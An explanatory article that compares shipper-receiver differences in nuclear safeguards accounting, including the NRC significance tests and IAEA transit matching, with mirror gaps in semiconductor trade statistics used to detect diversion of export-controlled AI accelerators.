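# Shipper-receiver differences in nuclear safeguards and mirror gaps in semiconductor trade statistics

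## How one shipment comes to have two recorded quantities

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting rules and inspections that national authorities and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use to check that uranium and plutonium stay in declared peaceful use. When this material moves between two facilities, the shipper records how much it sent, and the receiver measures and records how much arrived. The shipper's figure minus the receiver's is the shipper-receiver difference (SRD). It is rarely zero, since measurements made with different scales and in different laboratories seldom match to the gram.

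Foreign trade produces a similar pair of records. Customs officers in the exporting country record a shipment when it leaves, officers in the importing country record it when it arrives, and both governments publish monthly totals. The two governments' figures for the same flow are called mirror statistics. The mirror gap is the exporter's figure minus the importer's for one product, one pair of countries and one period. For semiconductors, the gap can reach billions of dollars.

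The United States restricts exports of AI accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic used in AI, and its officials worry about diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or country that export rules forbid. In nuclear safeguards, diversion means the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use, and shipper-receiver differences are one tool for detecting it. A gap in trade figures looks like similar evidence, but how similar it is depends on how each pair of figures is produced. This is easiest to see by following one object through each system.

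### A cylinder of uranium hexafluoride

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most power reactors. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually to between 3 and 5 percent, by processing the uranium as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas when gently heated. The plant ships the enriched UF6 to a factory that makes it into reactor fuel. It travels in a steel cylinder, commonly the standard 30B, which holds a little over two tonnes.

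The enrichment plant can't weigh the uranium-235 in a full cylinder directly, so it calculates the quantity. Its staff weigh the cylinder and subtract the weight of the empty cylinder (the tare), which both companies have agreed on beforehand. A laboratory analyzes a sample to determine what fraction of the UF6 is uranium and what fraction of that uranium is uranium-235. Multiplying the net weight by both fractions gives the quantity of uranium-235. Coleman (2023), in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a guide to calculating shipper-receiver differences from the fuel maker Westinghouse, suggests that this may be the simplest case, because each cylinder is its own batch. A batch is nuclear material that the accounts handle as one unit, with one stated composition and quantity, and it can also consist of many small containers.

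The factory's role begins before the cylinder leaves. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American fuel plants, recommends in *Shipping, Receiving, and Internal Transfer of Special Nuclear Material* (2017) that the receiver have an agent, independent of the shipper, who watches the sampling, seals the sample against tampering and verifies the identity of the filled cylinder. The receiver's laboratory can then analyze the sample itself. But if both laboratories analyze portions of the same unrepresentative sample, their results will be wrong in the same direction, so the SRD will stay near zero and won't reveal the error.

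In the United States, the shipper records the consignment on a transaction report, NRC Form 741, normally with one batch per line, so four cylinders take four lines. When the shipment arrives, the factory's staff count the cylinders, read their identity numbers, inspect the seals, weigh everything and compare the results with the papers. Next, the factory measures the contents. Most factories use samples, according to the NRC, but a factory may instead measure the uranium-235 share without opening the cylinder and apply a uranium percentage established from earlier measurements. The factory then adds its own data to the transaction report.

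With invented but realistic figures, the two sets of measurements might look like this:

| | Shipper | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Net weight of UF6 | 2,200.0 kg | 2,199.0 kg |
| Uranium in the UF6 | 67.60% | 67.59% |
| Uranium-235 in the uranium | 4.500% | 4.495% |
| Uranium-235 | 66,924 g | 66,809 g |

The SRD is 115 grams of uranium-235, or 0.17 percent of the shipment. About 74 of those grams come from the isotopic analysis, although the laboratories' results differ by just 0.005 percentage points. About 30 grams come from the scales, whose readings differ by one kilogram. Staff at the plant Coleman describes track total uranium as well as uranium-235 to tell such causes apart, because a faulty scale affects both quantities, while a faulty isotopic analysis affects only the uranium-235.

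The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for safeguards agreements under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Its paragraph 114 defines the shipper-receiver difference (SRD) batch by batch, comparing the amount that the shipping material balance area states with the amount that the receiving area measures. A material balance area is an area in which the operator accounts for all nuclear material entering, leaving and present. Most facilities form one area, but large plants may contain several, so a transfer between two buildings on the same site can also have an SRD.

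When a cylinder is to cross a border, the model agreement also requires the exporting state to notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before the plant prepares the material for shipping. The notice identifies the material, its destination and, if possible, its expected quantity and composition. The importing state gives notice as well. The duty applies above one "effective kilogram". For uranium of this kind, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The cylinder in the example comes to 1,487 × 0.045², or about 3 effective kilograms, so the IAEA would know of it before it moved.

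### The same error in the receiver's stock

An SRD concerns a transfer. For the stock inside one material balance area, safeguards use a different figure, material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the last physical inventory plus recorded increases minus recorded decreases. The physical inventory is what staff find and measure when they take stock.

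A bookkeeping rule connects material unaccounted for (MUF) with the shipper-receiver difference (SRD). Under the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the receiver first reports a delivery at the shipper's value. If the receiver then measures a different quantity, it reports the SRD as an adjustment, dated the day it determined the difference, and the book inventory changes to the receiver's value.

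Suppose a factory holds 20 kg of uranium-235 and receives a cylinder that the shipper records as containing 10.0 kg. The shipper's laboratory measures too high, and the cylinder actually contains 9.8 kg. (A real error would be far smaller.) The factory's measurements are exact, and nothing else enters or leaves.

| What the factory does | SRD | Book inventory | Physical inventory | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
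| Measures the cylinder and books the SRD | 0.2 kg | 29.8 kg | 29.8 kg | 0 |
| Accepts the shipper's value unmeasured | None recorded | 30.0 kg | 29.8 kg | 0.2 kg |
| Measures, books the SRD, then loses 0.1 kg in the plant | 0.2 kg | 29.8 kg | 29.7 kg | 0.1 kg |

If the factory accepts the shipper's value, its accounts are 0.2 kg short even though no uranium has been lost, and staff may search the plant for material that never arrived. Measuring the cylinder lets the factory record the discrepancy as a difference between the two companies' measurements, so that material unaccounted for (MUF) reflects what happens inside the factory.

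The NRC notes that some American plants typically keep the shipper's values as long as the SRD is small and passes a statistical test, while others record their own values for every receipt. In the first example, a plant that keeps the shipper's value carries the 115 grams into its own balance, which hardly matters for one cylinder. Coleman is more concerned about a steady bias in a supplier's laboratory, which may be too small to noticeably affect a single balance but adds up over years of deliveries. Weighing the cylinders on arrival would probably reveal material that went missing in transit, but not a laboratory error, which doesn't affect the weight. Coleman therefore recommends that the receiver pick at least 15 batches at random in each balance period, take at least two samples from each and analyse every sample twice.

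Plants that handle uranium in bulk, for instance as powder or gas, normally have a nonzero MUF (material unaccounted for) because of measurement uncertainty and the nature of the process. MUF is an estimate of how much material might have been available to divert, and the IAEA does not treat a nonzero value in itself as a sign of diversion.

### A server with AI accelerators

Now take a server with eight AI accelerators, which a company in Taiwan builds and sells for $300,000 to a data-centre operator in Malaysia.

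American law applies to this sale although neither party is American. The United States controls accelerators above set performance levels, under the control numbers 3A090 and 4A090 listed in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and suppliers need a licence to send them to China, Hong Kong or Macau, or to companies with headquarters there. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has judged applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), this covers only exports from the United States, and applications to send the same chips from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. The most advanced American chips remain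 off limits to China, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported in November. A further BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, and for shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier meets reporting conditions.

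Once the seller has the licence, it or its customs broker files an export declaration in Taiwan. The declaration identifies the parties and the destination, describes the goods, and gives their number, weight, value and HS code, which classifies them under the international Harmonized System. The first six digits of the code mean the same in every country that uses the system, and governments add further digits. A server often falls under 8471.50, which covers the processing units of computers, and an AI server can have the same code as an ordinary web server. The code has no fixed relation to 3A090 or 4A090, so a six-digit trade total does not separate controlled goods from uncontrolled ones.

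When the server arrives in Malaysia, the buyer's broker files an import declaration with much the same entries. The importer again chooses an HS code and states a value, but the value is normally on a different basis from the exporter's. Export statistics usually value goods free on board (FOB), which is the price of the goods plus the cost of getting them onto the ship or aircraft in the exporting country. Import statistics usually use cost, insurance and freight (CIF), which adds the cost of insuring and carrying the goods to the importing country. If the $300,000 is an FOB price and the flight and insurance cost $6,000, Taiwan records $300,000 and Malaysia records $306,000. Both countries have recorded the sale correctly, but the mirror gap is minus $6,000.

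Customs officers open only a fraction of shipments. Usually both figures are declarations, and both may come from the same commercial invoice. Comparing them is a weaker check than the one at the fuel factory, where the receiver makes its own measurement and compares it with the shipper's statement. If both brokers copy a false invoice, the two figures differ only by the cost of freight.

After clearance, the statistical offices add the server to everything else shipped under the same code between the same two countries that month. The published line gives a value and usually a weight or a number of units. It does not include the buyer, the accelerator model or the serial numbers, though the declarations and supporting commercial papers may include some of these.

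The fuel factory can trace its 115 grams to one numbered cylinder and weigh it again, but a mirror gap comes from totals of many unidentified shipments. Suppose three of these servers leave Taiwan for Malaysia in June. Taiwan records $900,000, and Malaysia records two servers at $612,000. The gap of $288,000 would be the same if the missing server landed on 1 July, if a broker entered it under another code, or if someone sent it to China instead. If a server that left Taiwan in May also arrived in June, Malaysia would record three servers at $918,000. The gap would then be minus $18,000, the same as if all three June servers had been delivered and recorded normally.

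## How safeguards decide whether a difference is significant

The two measurements of the uranium hexafluoride cylinder differed by 115 grams of uranium-235. Either measurement error or theft could explain the difference. To judge which is more likely, the receiver first has to know how large a difference measurement error usually produces when nothing is missing.

### The combined standard error

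Suppose a shipment contains T grams of uranium-235 and all of it arrives. The shipper reports T plus an error e_S, and the receiver reports T plus an error e_R. When the receiver subtracts one figure from the other, the true quantity cancels out:

SRD = (T + e_S) − (T + e_R) = e_S − e_R

Neither party knows its error in a particular measurement. Each can estimate the usual size of its errors, though, by measuring the same material repeatedly and by measuring standards whose content a laboratory has certified. This usual size is the standard error, σ, and its square is the variance. If the two errors are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the combined standard error, which the NRC defines in its guide on shipping and receiving:

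combined standard error = √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

If each party has a standard error of 100 grams, the combined standard error is 141 grams rather than 200, because the two errors partly cancel about as often as they reinforce each other.

The receiver generally measures without knowing the shipper's values (Coggshall 1969, *Detection and Analysis of Shipper-Receiver Differences*), which helps keep their errors independent. If they share a sample, their errors are correlated, because any sampling error affects both values and cancels out of the SRD. A combined standard error that includes the sampling error on both sides is then too large, which makes the test too lenient.

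Sometimes the shipper doesn't supply its standard error. The NRC then lets the receiver assume that the shipper's error is equal to its own, but no greater:

combined standard error = √(σ_R² + σ_R²) = 1.414 σ_R

The cap matters because a larger assumed error would let larger differences pass. Coleman considers the assumption reasonable when both parties use similar scales and analytical methods, and suggests audits to check it. The shipper's error can also be estimated from past shipments, as another check. If the SRDs of many honest shipments have a standard deviation of 120 grams, and the receiver's standard error is 70 grams, the shipper's must be about √(120² − 70²), or 97 grams. *Estimating shipper/receiver measurement error variances by use of ANOVA* describes a more formal method, which uses standard statistical software to estimate the variances and also detects a consistent bias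 between the two parties.

### Two conditions for significance

Under the NRC's guide, an SRD is significant if it exceeds both twice the combined standard error and a minimum quantity. For plants that make fuel from low-enriched uranium, the minimum is 500 grams of uranium-235. The federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Special Nuclear Material of Low Strategic Significance*, requires these plants to resolve any SRD that exceeds both limits for a shipment.

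For example, a shipment of four cylinders might hold a total of 270 kg of uranium-235. The percentages are standard errors in that total.

| Standard error on each side | Combined standard error | Twice that | SRD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (270 g) | 382 g | 764 g | 600 g | Not significant: within the statistical limit |
| 0.05% (135 g) | 191 g | 382 g | 450 g | Not significant: beyond the statistical limit but under 500 g |
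| 0.05% (135 g) | 191 g | 382 g | 600 g | Significant |

The same 600-gram difference passes in the first row and fails in the last because better measurements make error a less plausible explanation.

Either condition alone would work badly. If the plant used only the 500-gram minimum, then with errors of 0.1 percent on each side about one honest shipment in five would exceed it, and staff would spend much of their time investigating their own scales. (These frequencies assume that errors follow the normal distribution.)

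If the plant used only the statistical limit, about one in 22 shipments with no real discrepancy would exceed it. More precise measurements would not make these false alarms rarer, because the limit shrinks along with the errors, but the differences that trigger them would be smaller. Adding the 500-gram minimum cuts the false alarms in the 0.05 percent case to about one shipment in 110.

In practice, the larger of the two limits applies. With errors of 0.1 percent on each side, the statistical limit exceeds 500 grams once a shipment holds more than about 177 kg of uranium-235, or between two and three cylinders. For a single cylinder, the 500-gram minimum applies, so the 115-gram difference in the original example would pass easily. It would pass even with errors of 0.05 percent, although the statistical limit would then be only about 95 grams.

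The 500-gram figure reflects how much uranium the NRC considers worth pursuing, and it appears in the agency's other rules. Enrichment plants must be able to detect the unauthorized removal of 500 grams or more of uranium-235, and fuel plants need not track individual items containing less than that, up to a total of 50 kg. Coleman calls the figure a good indicator of how serious an anomaly is, but says that exceeding it does not necessarily mean loss or theft. Staff at the plant Coleman describes also investigate smaller differences that exceed the statistical limit for a batch, but they put most of their effort into the larger ones.

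For material closer to weapons use, the NRC keeps the factor of two but lowers the minimum. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces the rule for material of "moderate strategic significance", which includes uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. The strictest rule, in eCFR's *Quality assurance and accounting requirements*, covers plants with large amounts of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched to 20 percent or more.

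| Material | Minimum quantity |
|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | 500 g of uranium-235 |
| Moderate strategic significance | 300 g of uranium-235, or 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233 |
| Large amounts of weapons-usable material | 50 g or 0.5% of the container, lot or shipment, whichever is larger |

An SRD within the limit doesn't prove that all the material arrived. In the 270 kg shipment with errors of 0.1 percent, a theft of 764 grams would have an even chance of staying below the limit. The loss would have to reach about 1.4 kg for the test to detect it 95 percent of the time. With errors of 0.05 percent, a loss of about 810 grams would be enough for that detection rate.

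This gives a plant a perverse incentive to measure badly, since larger errors mean fewer differences to explain. The regulation for fuel plants restricts this by capping the whole plant's measurement uncertainty. In each inventory period, twice the standard error must stay below the greater of 9,000 grams of uranium-235 or 0.25 percent of the active inventory. This limit is loose compared with a 500-gram threshold for one shipment.

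### Random and systematic error

So far a single percentage has represented all of a laboratory's errors, which is adequate for one shipment but not for a series. Random errors change unpredictably from one measurement to the next, while systematic errors repeat, for instance because a scale reads slightly high or the certified value of a reference standard is slightly wrong.

Suppose a plant measures n cylinders, each with a random standard error of σ grams. The variances add up to nσ², so the standard error of the total is √n × σ. This grows more slowly than the amount of uranium because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the scale also reads b grams too high for every cylinder, those errors don't cancel, and they add n × b grams to the measured total.

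Bowen and Bennett (1988), in *Statistical Methods for Nuclear Material Management*, a handbook written for the NRC, work through the receipts of a hypothetical fuel plant. It receives 28 cylinders, each holding 2,000 kg of uranium. The random standard error is 0.5 percent per cylinder, and a systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.1 percent affects all the cylinders alike. Extending their assumptions to other numbers of cylinders gives:

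| Cylinders | Random error in the total | Systematic error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kg | 2 kg |
| 4 | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| 25 | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| 28 | 53 kg | 56 kg |
| 100 | 100 kg | 200 kg |

For one cylinder, the systematic error is only a fifth of the random error, so it hardly matters. For 25 cylinders the two are equal, and for 100 the systematic error is twice as large. For the 28 cylinders in the handbook's example, the random error is 53 kg and the systematic error is 56 kg, so the total standard error is √(53² + 56²), or 77 kg.

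Repeated measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. If a laboratory analyzes a cylinder four times and averages the results, it halves the random error of the analysis, but an error in the instrument's calibration affects all four results equally and remains in the average.

### Cumulative SRDs

The steady laboratory bias that concerns Coleman can therefore pass the test on every shipment, and so can repeated small thefts. To detect either, a plant calculates the cumulative SRD, the net sum of the SRDs over a series of shipments.

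In the earlier example of 270 kg shipments with random errors of 0.05 percent on each side, a shipper's laboratory that measures 0.03 percent too high would add 81 grams to every SRD.

| Shipments | Difference due to the bias | Twice the combined standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 g | 382 g |
| 4 | 324 g | 764 g |
| 23 | 1,863 g | 1,831 g |
| 100 | 8,100 g | 3,818 g |

The bias can't be detected in a single shipment. On average, the accumulated bias exceeds the statistical limit at the 23rd shipment, though random errors may make the total difference cross the limit earlier or later.

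The eCFR regulation for plants with large amounts of weapons-usable material requires them to investigate when their cumulative SRD over six months exceeds one formula kilogram or 0.1 percent of the total amount received, whichever is larger. The NRC's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting* defines a formula kilogram as one kilogram of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. Plutonium and uranium-233 count 2.5 times their weight, so 400 grams of plutonium make one formula kilogram. The 0.1 percent limit is larger only when receipts exceed 1,000 formula kilograms.

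Suppose such a plant receives 20 shipments in six months, each with 25 kg of uranium-235, and each arrives 60 grams short. No single difference is significant, because the minimum for 25 kg is 125 grams. But after the 17th shipment the cumulative SRD is 1,020 grams and the plant has to investigate. If each shipment were 45 grams short, the total would be 900 grams and the rule would not apply. A thief at this plant could stay under the threshold, but would need more than two and a half years to collect five formula kilograms, the quantity the NRC treats as strategically important.

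Under the regulation, the investigation is meant to find and reduce measurement bias. The NRC's guide on shipping and receiving also lists protracted theft or diversion as a possible cause of a large cumulative shipper-receiver difference (SRD). The rule has no statistical condition, so a plant must act on a large cumulative SRD even if known measurement errors could explain it.

The sum is net, so differences in opposite directions cancel. The rule groups shipments by material type and measurement system, so one supplier's high readings could hide another's low ones. Coleman's plant therefore keeps a running total for each supplier as well as one for all suppliers together. It does so voluntarily, since the regulation for low-enriched fuel plants contains no cumulative test.

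After each batch, staff there plot the running total against upper and lower limits that move farther apart as deliveries accumulate. The total also helps them estimate how much of the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) comes from disagreements with suppliers. If the scale for incoming cylinders is biased and the scale for finished fuel rods is not, the plant will appear to gain or lose uranium. According to Coleman, the trend in the SRDs may be the only reason to suspect the cylinder scale.

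Coleman advises starting such a chart at a meaningful point, like the arrival of a new supplier or a change of equipment, and restarting it once someone has corrected a known bias. The chart's limits don't account for repeated checks, which matters if a plant checks the total after every delivery. With random errors alone, the probability of crossing a limit is about 5 percent for a single check, but the probability of crossing one at least once in 20 checks is nearly one in four.

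### Two formulas for the cumulative limit

Coleman's paper calculates the limit for a series of batches in two ways and treats them as equivalent. The first squares the total mass of uranium-235 in the series and multiplies it by the relative variance of the measurements. The second calculates a variance for each batch and adds them. The two methods give the same result for random error but can give very different results for systematic error.

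Let there be n batches of m grams, each measured once, with a relative random error r and a relative systematic error s. For one party, the variances are:

Squared total mass: (nm)² × (r²/n + s²) = nm²r² + n²m²s²

Sum of batch variances: n × m²(r² + s²) = nm²r² + nm²s²

The random terms are identical, but the systematic term is n times larger in the first formula because a shared error grows in proportion to the mass. Adding the batch variances treats the systematic error as if it were independent for each batch. The two formulas give the same answer for a single batch or when there is no systematic error.

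With cylinders of 67.5 kg of uranium-235, a random error of 0.04 percent and a systematic error of 0.03 percent on each side, the limits at twice the combined standard error are:

| Cylinders | Limit from the sum of batch variances | Limit from the squared total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 g | 95 g |
| 4 | 191 g | 275 g |
| 25 | 477 g | 1,482 g |
| 100 | 955 g | 5,778 g |

After 100 cylinders, the second limit is six times the first. If the systematic errors stay the same, a series with no diversion would have about a three-in-four chance of exceeding the first limit.

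A total that crosses the narrower limit shows that the laboratories disagree consistently. Coleman interprets this result as confidence that at least one bias exists between the facilities, and calls small biases of this kind "the rule, not the exception". Someone trying to improve a laboratory may prefer this limit. Someone looking for theft needs the wider limit, which tests whether the total exceeds what the laboratories' known systematic errors could produce.

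The correct limit often lies between the two. Bowen and Bennett point out that the period over which a systematic error stays constant need not match the accounting period. A laboratory that recalibrates its instruments every month may replace one systematic error with another, and the errors of different months can partly cancel. In the squared-mass formula, the divisor for the random term is the number of measurements in the whole series. Using the number for one batch by mistake gives 382 grams for four cylinders instead of 275.

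### A test that presumes a loss

The tests described so far start from the presumption that nothing is missing, and the data have to overturn it. For plants outside the United States, Coleman recommends a test that works the other way round. The plant and the other interested parties first choose a quantity whose loss from one consignment would matter to them, for reasons of security, money or both. The receiver then presumes that this much is missing, and holds the shipment until the measurements make that implausible. It releases the shipment only if

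SRD < G − k × combined standard error

where G is the chosen quantity and k sets the level of confidence. Coleman suggests 2 for a confidence above roughly 95 percent, or 1.3 for about 90 percent.

For the 270 kg shipment, with G set at 500 grams and k at 2, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Standard error on each side | NRC rule: investigate above | Reversed test: release below |
|---|---|---|
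| 0.1% | 764 g | −264 g |
| 0.05% | 500 g | 118 g |
| 0.02% | 500 g | 347 g |

Poor measurements make the NRC rule more lenient and the reversed test stricter. With the measurement errors in the first row, the receiver can't rule out a loss of 500 grams even if its result matches the shipper's exactly. The NRC rule would pass such a shipment, but the reversed test would require the receiver to find at least 264 grams more than the shipper stated before releasing it.

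If 500 grams were missing, the NRC rule would raise an alarm about a quarter of the time with errors of 0.1 percent and half the time with errors of 0.05 percent. The reversed test would release the shipment in only about 2 percent of cases, whatever the errors. But it would also hold many shipments with nothing missing, about three in four when errors are 0.1 percent and 27 percent when they are 0.05 percent. Setting k at 1.3 reduces the 27 percent to about 9 percent, but then the test releases one in ten of the shipments that are 500 grams short. The reversed test both catches the loss reliably and lets through nearly all shipments with nothing missing only when errors are 0.02 percent.

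### Measurement error as the only innocent cause

Every version of the statistical test assumes that measurement error is the only innocent cause of a difference, and that the parties know how large this error usually is.

The first assumption is deliberately false. People mistype numbers, and some material stays behind in containers. Coleman calls the assumption "perhaps" an assertion and explains that it is useful because the limit then makes no allowance for such causes, so a difference that comes from one of them is more likely to exceed it. The test is meant to find mistakes as well as thefts. When the agency withdrew an older guide, the NRC's *Evaluation of Shipper-Receiver Differences in the Transfer Of Special Nuclear Materials* listed diversion, theft, loss and misstatement of the amount as things SRDs help to detect. A significant result doesn't identify which of these happened,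 so it leads to an investigation.

When thefts are rare, most of the shipments that fail a test can be false alarms. Suppose that one shipment in 10,000 involves a theft, that the test always catches it, and that one percent of the other shipments also fail. Out of 10,000 shipments, about 101 would fail, and only one of those would involve a theft.

Bowen and Bennett therefore consider a limit based on measurement error alone appropriate for deciding whether an accounting discrepancy needs investigating. They say a limit used to decide whether someone has diverted material must also allow for any other innocent causes that the accountants haven't eliminated. They are writing mainly about inventories, but the reasoning applies equally to transfers. It would apply more strongly to trade figures, where timing and classification can create a gap without any measurement error.

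The second assumption is also doubtful, because analysts usually work from estimates of each measurement method's random and systematic errors, as Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. Coleman warns that a plant that overestimates its errors may discover much later that it has lost material, while staff at a plant that underestimates them will search for material it never had.

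Estimates of systematic error are the least reliable, because a laboratory that calibrates an instrument a few times a year learns little about how much its calibrations vary. Bowen and Bennett note that these estimates may rest on very few independent observations, which can seriously undermine the test. If a laboratory bases its standard error on six observations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. With a calculated limit of 382 grams, the true limit could then be anywhere between about 240 and 940 grams.

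## How shipments are matched and differences resolved

The factory must look for a cause when an SRD is significant. How much it learns depends largely on what its staff did when the truck arrived, because a broken seal or a wrong cylinder number is fairly easy to trace on the first day but very hard a year later.

### Checks at receipt

The NRC recommends that staff count, identify, inspect and weigh the cylinders immediately after arrival, before measuring the contents. These checks should show whether anyone lost, stole or swapped material on the way, and catch packing and clerical mistakes.

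The checks run roughly from cheap to expensive, and each can reveal something that the earlier ones miss:

| What happened | First check likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The carrier delivered three cylinders instead of four | Count |
| The carrier delivered a cylinder meant for another customer | Identity number |
| Someone opened a cylinder on the road and closed it again | Seal |
| Someone removed UF6 after the shipper weighed the cylinder but before it applied the seal | Weight |
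| The shipper's laboratory overstated the enrichment | Measurement of the contents |

Weighing is a strong check against simple theft. A thief has to remove about 20 kg of UF6 enriched to 4.5 percent to get 600 grams of uranium-235, whereas the two companies' scales in the earlier example differed by only one kilogram.

Weighing a cylinder does not reveal a theft if the thief replaces the stolen material with an equal weight of other material. Suppose someone takes 100 kg of UF6 from a cylinder that holds 2,200 kg and replaces it with 100 kg of natural UF6. The weight stays the same, but the cylinder has lost about 2.6 kg of uranium-235. An isotopic measurement would easily detect this, because the uranium-235 share would fall from 4.50 to 4.33 percent, and the two laboratories in the example disagreed by 0.005 percentage points.

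The receiver may hire a contractor to make the measurements, as long as the contractor is independent of the shipper. The results are then compared both for each container or batch and for the whole shipment. American plants must resolve significant differences for the whole shipment, but Coleman notes that the IAEA can require a plant to resolve them batch by batch, as it does at the Westinghouse plant. Coleman advises against merging several batches into one weighted average, because that makes it hard to tell which batch caused a problem. If a batch consists of many small containers, staff can look for the one that seems wrong by comparing each container's net weight with the shipper's figure, using only the weighing error.

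The NRC accepts a uranium percentage from past measurements only for UF6, whose composition hardly varies. Powders and scrap vary more, so the NRC expects the plant to measure the mass, uranium content and isotopic composition of the material it receives. Scrap is the hardest to measure because a small sample may not represent the rest. A plant may therefore record a provisional value and adjust it after dissolving the scrap, which makes the contents easier to measure accurately.

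Some receivers need an exact measurement for their accounts but don't need the material for some time, so they store it. *Safeguards Uses of Confirmatory Measurements* (Coulter, 1985) distinguishes seven periods in which someone could divert such material. The earliest runs from the shipper's final measurement until the material enters the shipper's vault. If the receiver measures nothing until it takes the material out of its own vault, a shortage could date from almost any of these periods. A quicker check on arrival, such as a weighing or a radiation reading, would at least show whether the shortage arose before or after delivery.

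### Sealed items

A factory can't sample the material in a welded fuel rod without destroying the rod. The NRC calls such material encapsulated and lets the receiver accept the shipper's value if nondestructive assay, which measures radiation from outside the container, isn't practicable.

This is reasonable because the shipper could measure the uranium before sealing it in, by weighing the fuel pellets and analyzing samples from the same lot. The number on the rod links it to the records of those measurements. If the number is right and the weld is intact, the contents haven't changed since they were measured, apart from radioactive decay, so the receiver doesn't need to measure the uranium again to know that nobody has removed any.

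A seal takes the place of the weld on a shipping container. *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares*, a 1986 article by Nardi, the head of the IAEA's data processing section for safeguards, describes the procedure for international transfers. After a state gives advance notice, the IAEA can send inspectors to verify the material before it leaves. They then seal the container so that anyone who opens it will leave traces.

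Numbers and seals protect only against changes after the shipper's measurement. If that measurement was wrong, the receiver copies the error into its own books, where it may go unnoticed for years, until somebody opens the item and measures its contents.

### Matching the reports

IAEA inspectors can't attend every delivery, so the agency also compares states' reports, pairing each reported shipment with the report of its receipt. This is called transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, estimated that the IAEA received reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 concerned transfers within or between countries. The agency's software matched about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only about 25 percent of the foreign ones.

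A match shows that the receiving state has acknowledged the delivery, not that the right quantity arrived. States first report a receipt at the shipper's value, so the receiver's report is easier to pair with the shipper's but largely repeats it. The receiving state separately reports the shipper-receiver difference (SRD), which shows how far the measurements disagree.

Nardi describes the procedure as it worked in the 1980s. The software listed every reported international shipment and kept searching for a corresponding report from the destination country. Its criteria were strict, so it was unlikely to pair the wrong reports, but it also rejected many correct pairs.

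The most common obstacle Nardi identifies is that the batch name had to be identical in both reports. Often the receiver didn't know the shipper's name for the batch, or needed to use its own. The software couldn't match the same material under two names, although an analyst could. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names*, found that receivers still had varying success in following the advice to report the shipper's batch name. They proposed linking batch names to the number on the cylinder, which stays the same when the receiver renames the batch. States didn't have to report that number.

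Regrouping causes a similar problem. A shipper might report 40 drums of uranium oxide as one batch, and the receiver might enter them as two batches of 25 and 15. The receiver might also combine several small shipments into one batch. In both cases all the material has arrived, but the receipts don't match the shipments one to one.

Country and facility codes can also be wrong. In one of Nardi's examples, country A sends material to country B but enters the code for country X. B correctly reports a receipt from A, under a different batch name. The software finds no receipt reported by X, and even an analyst can't match the shipment until someone notices the mistake. Gilligan and colleagues asked national officials to work through similar problems at a 2016 meeting. In one, an exporter had named a facility that no longer operated. In another, a ship broke down and returned to port two weeks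 after the exporting state had reported the shipment, so there was an export but no import.

Then there are dates. Material can spend weeks at sea, and a receiving country may report up to two months after delivery. Many shipments are therefore unmatched at any given moment simply because the second report isn't due yet. Nardi's figures for international shipments, as they stood at the end of May 1986, show the effect:

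| Year of shipment | Shipment records | Matched by software | Matched by hand | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 |
| 1986, to May | 3,533 | 720 | 943 | 1,870 |

More than half of the records for 1986 were unmatched, but only about one percent of those for 1982 to 1984. Nardi attributes most of the recent cases to receipts that countries had not yet reported. The older unmatched records, up to the third quarter of 1985, involved far less than a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Some shipments contain only milligrams for laboratory analysis, and the IAEA had begun to process such small quantities separately so that they wouldn't delay work on larger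 ones.

Some gaps come from the reporting rules. Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker explain that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must declare their shipments and receipts within set periods, while nuclear-weapon states report theirs voluntarily. One party to a transfer may therefore report it when the other doesn't, or may leave out details that the software needs. Nuclear-weapon states take part in a large share of the trade. The United States alone has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material since the mid-1950s, according to *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018).

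Domestic transfers probably match so much more often because one national authority handles both reports. It can require every facility to use the same codes and check for mismatches before it reports to the IAEA. For a foreign transfer, two authorities have to produce compatible reports without seeing each other's. In *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching*, Costantini (1990) also attributed the large amount of manual work to differences in national reporting. As a remedy, Costantini studied a program to help analysts find possible pairs among thousands of transactions.

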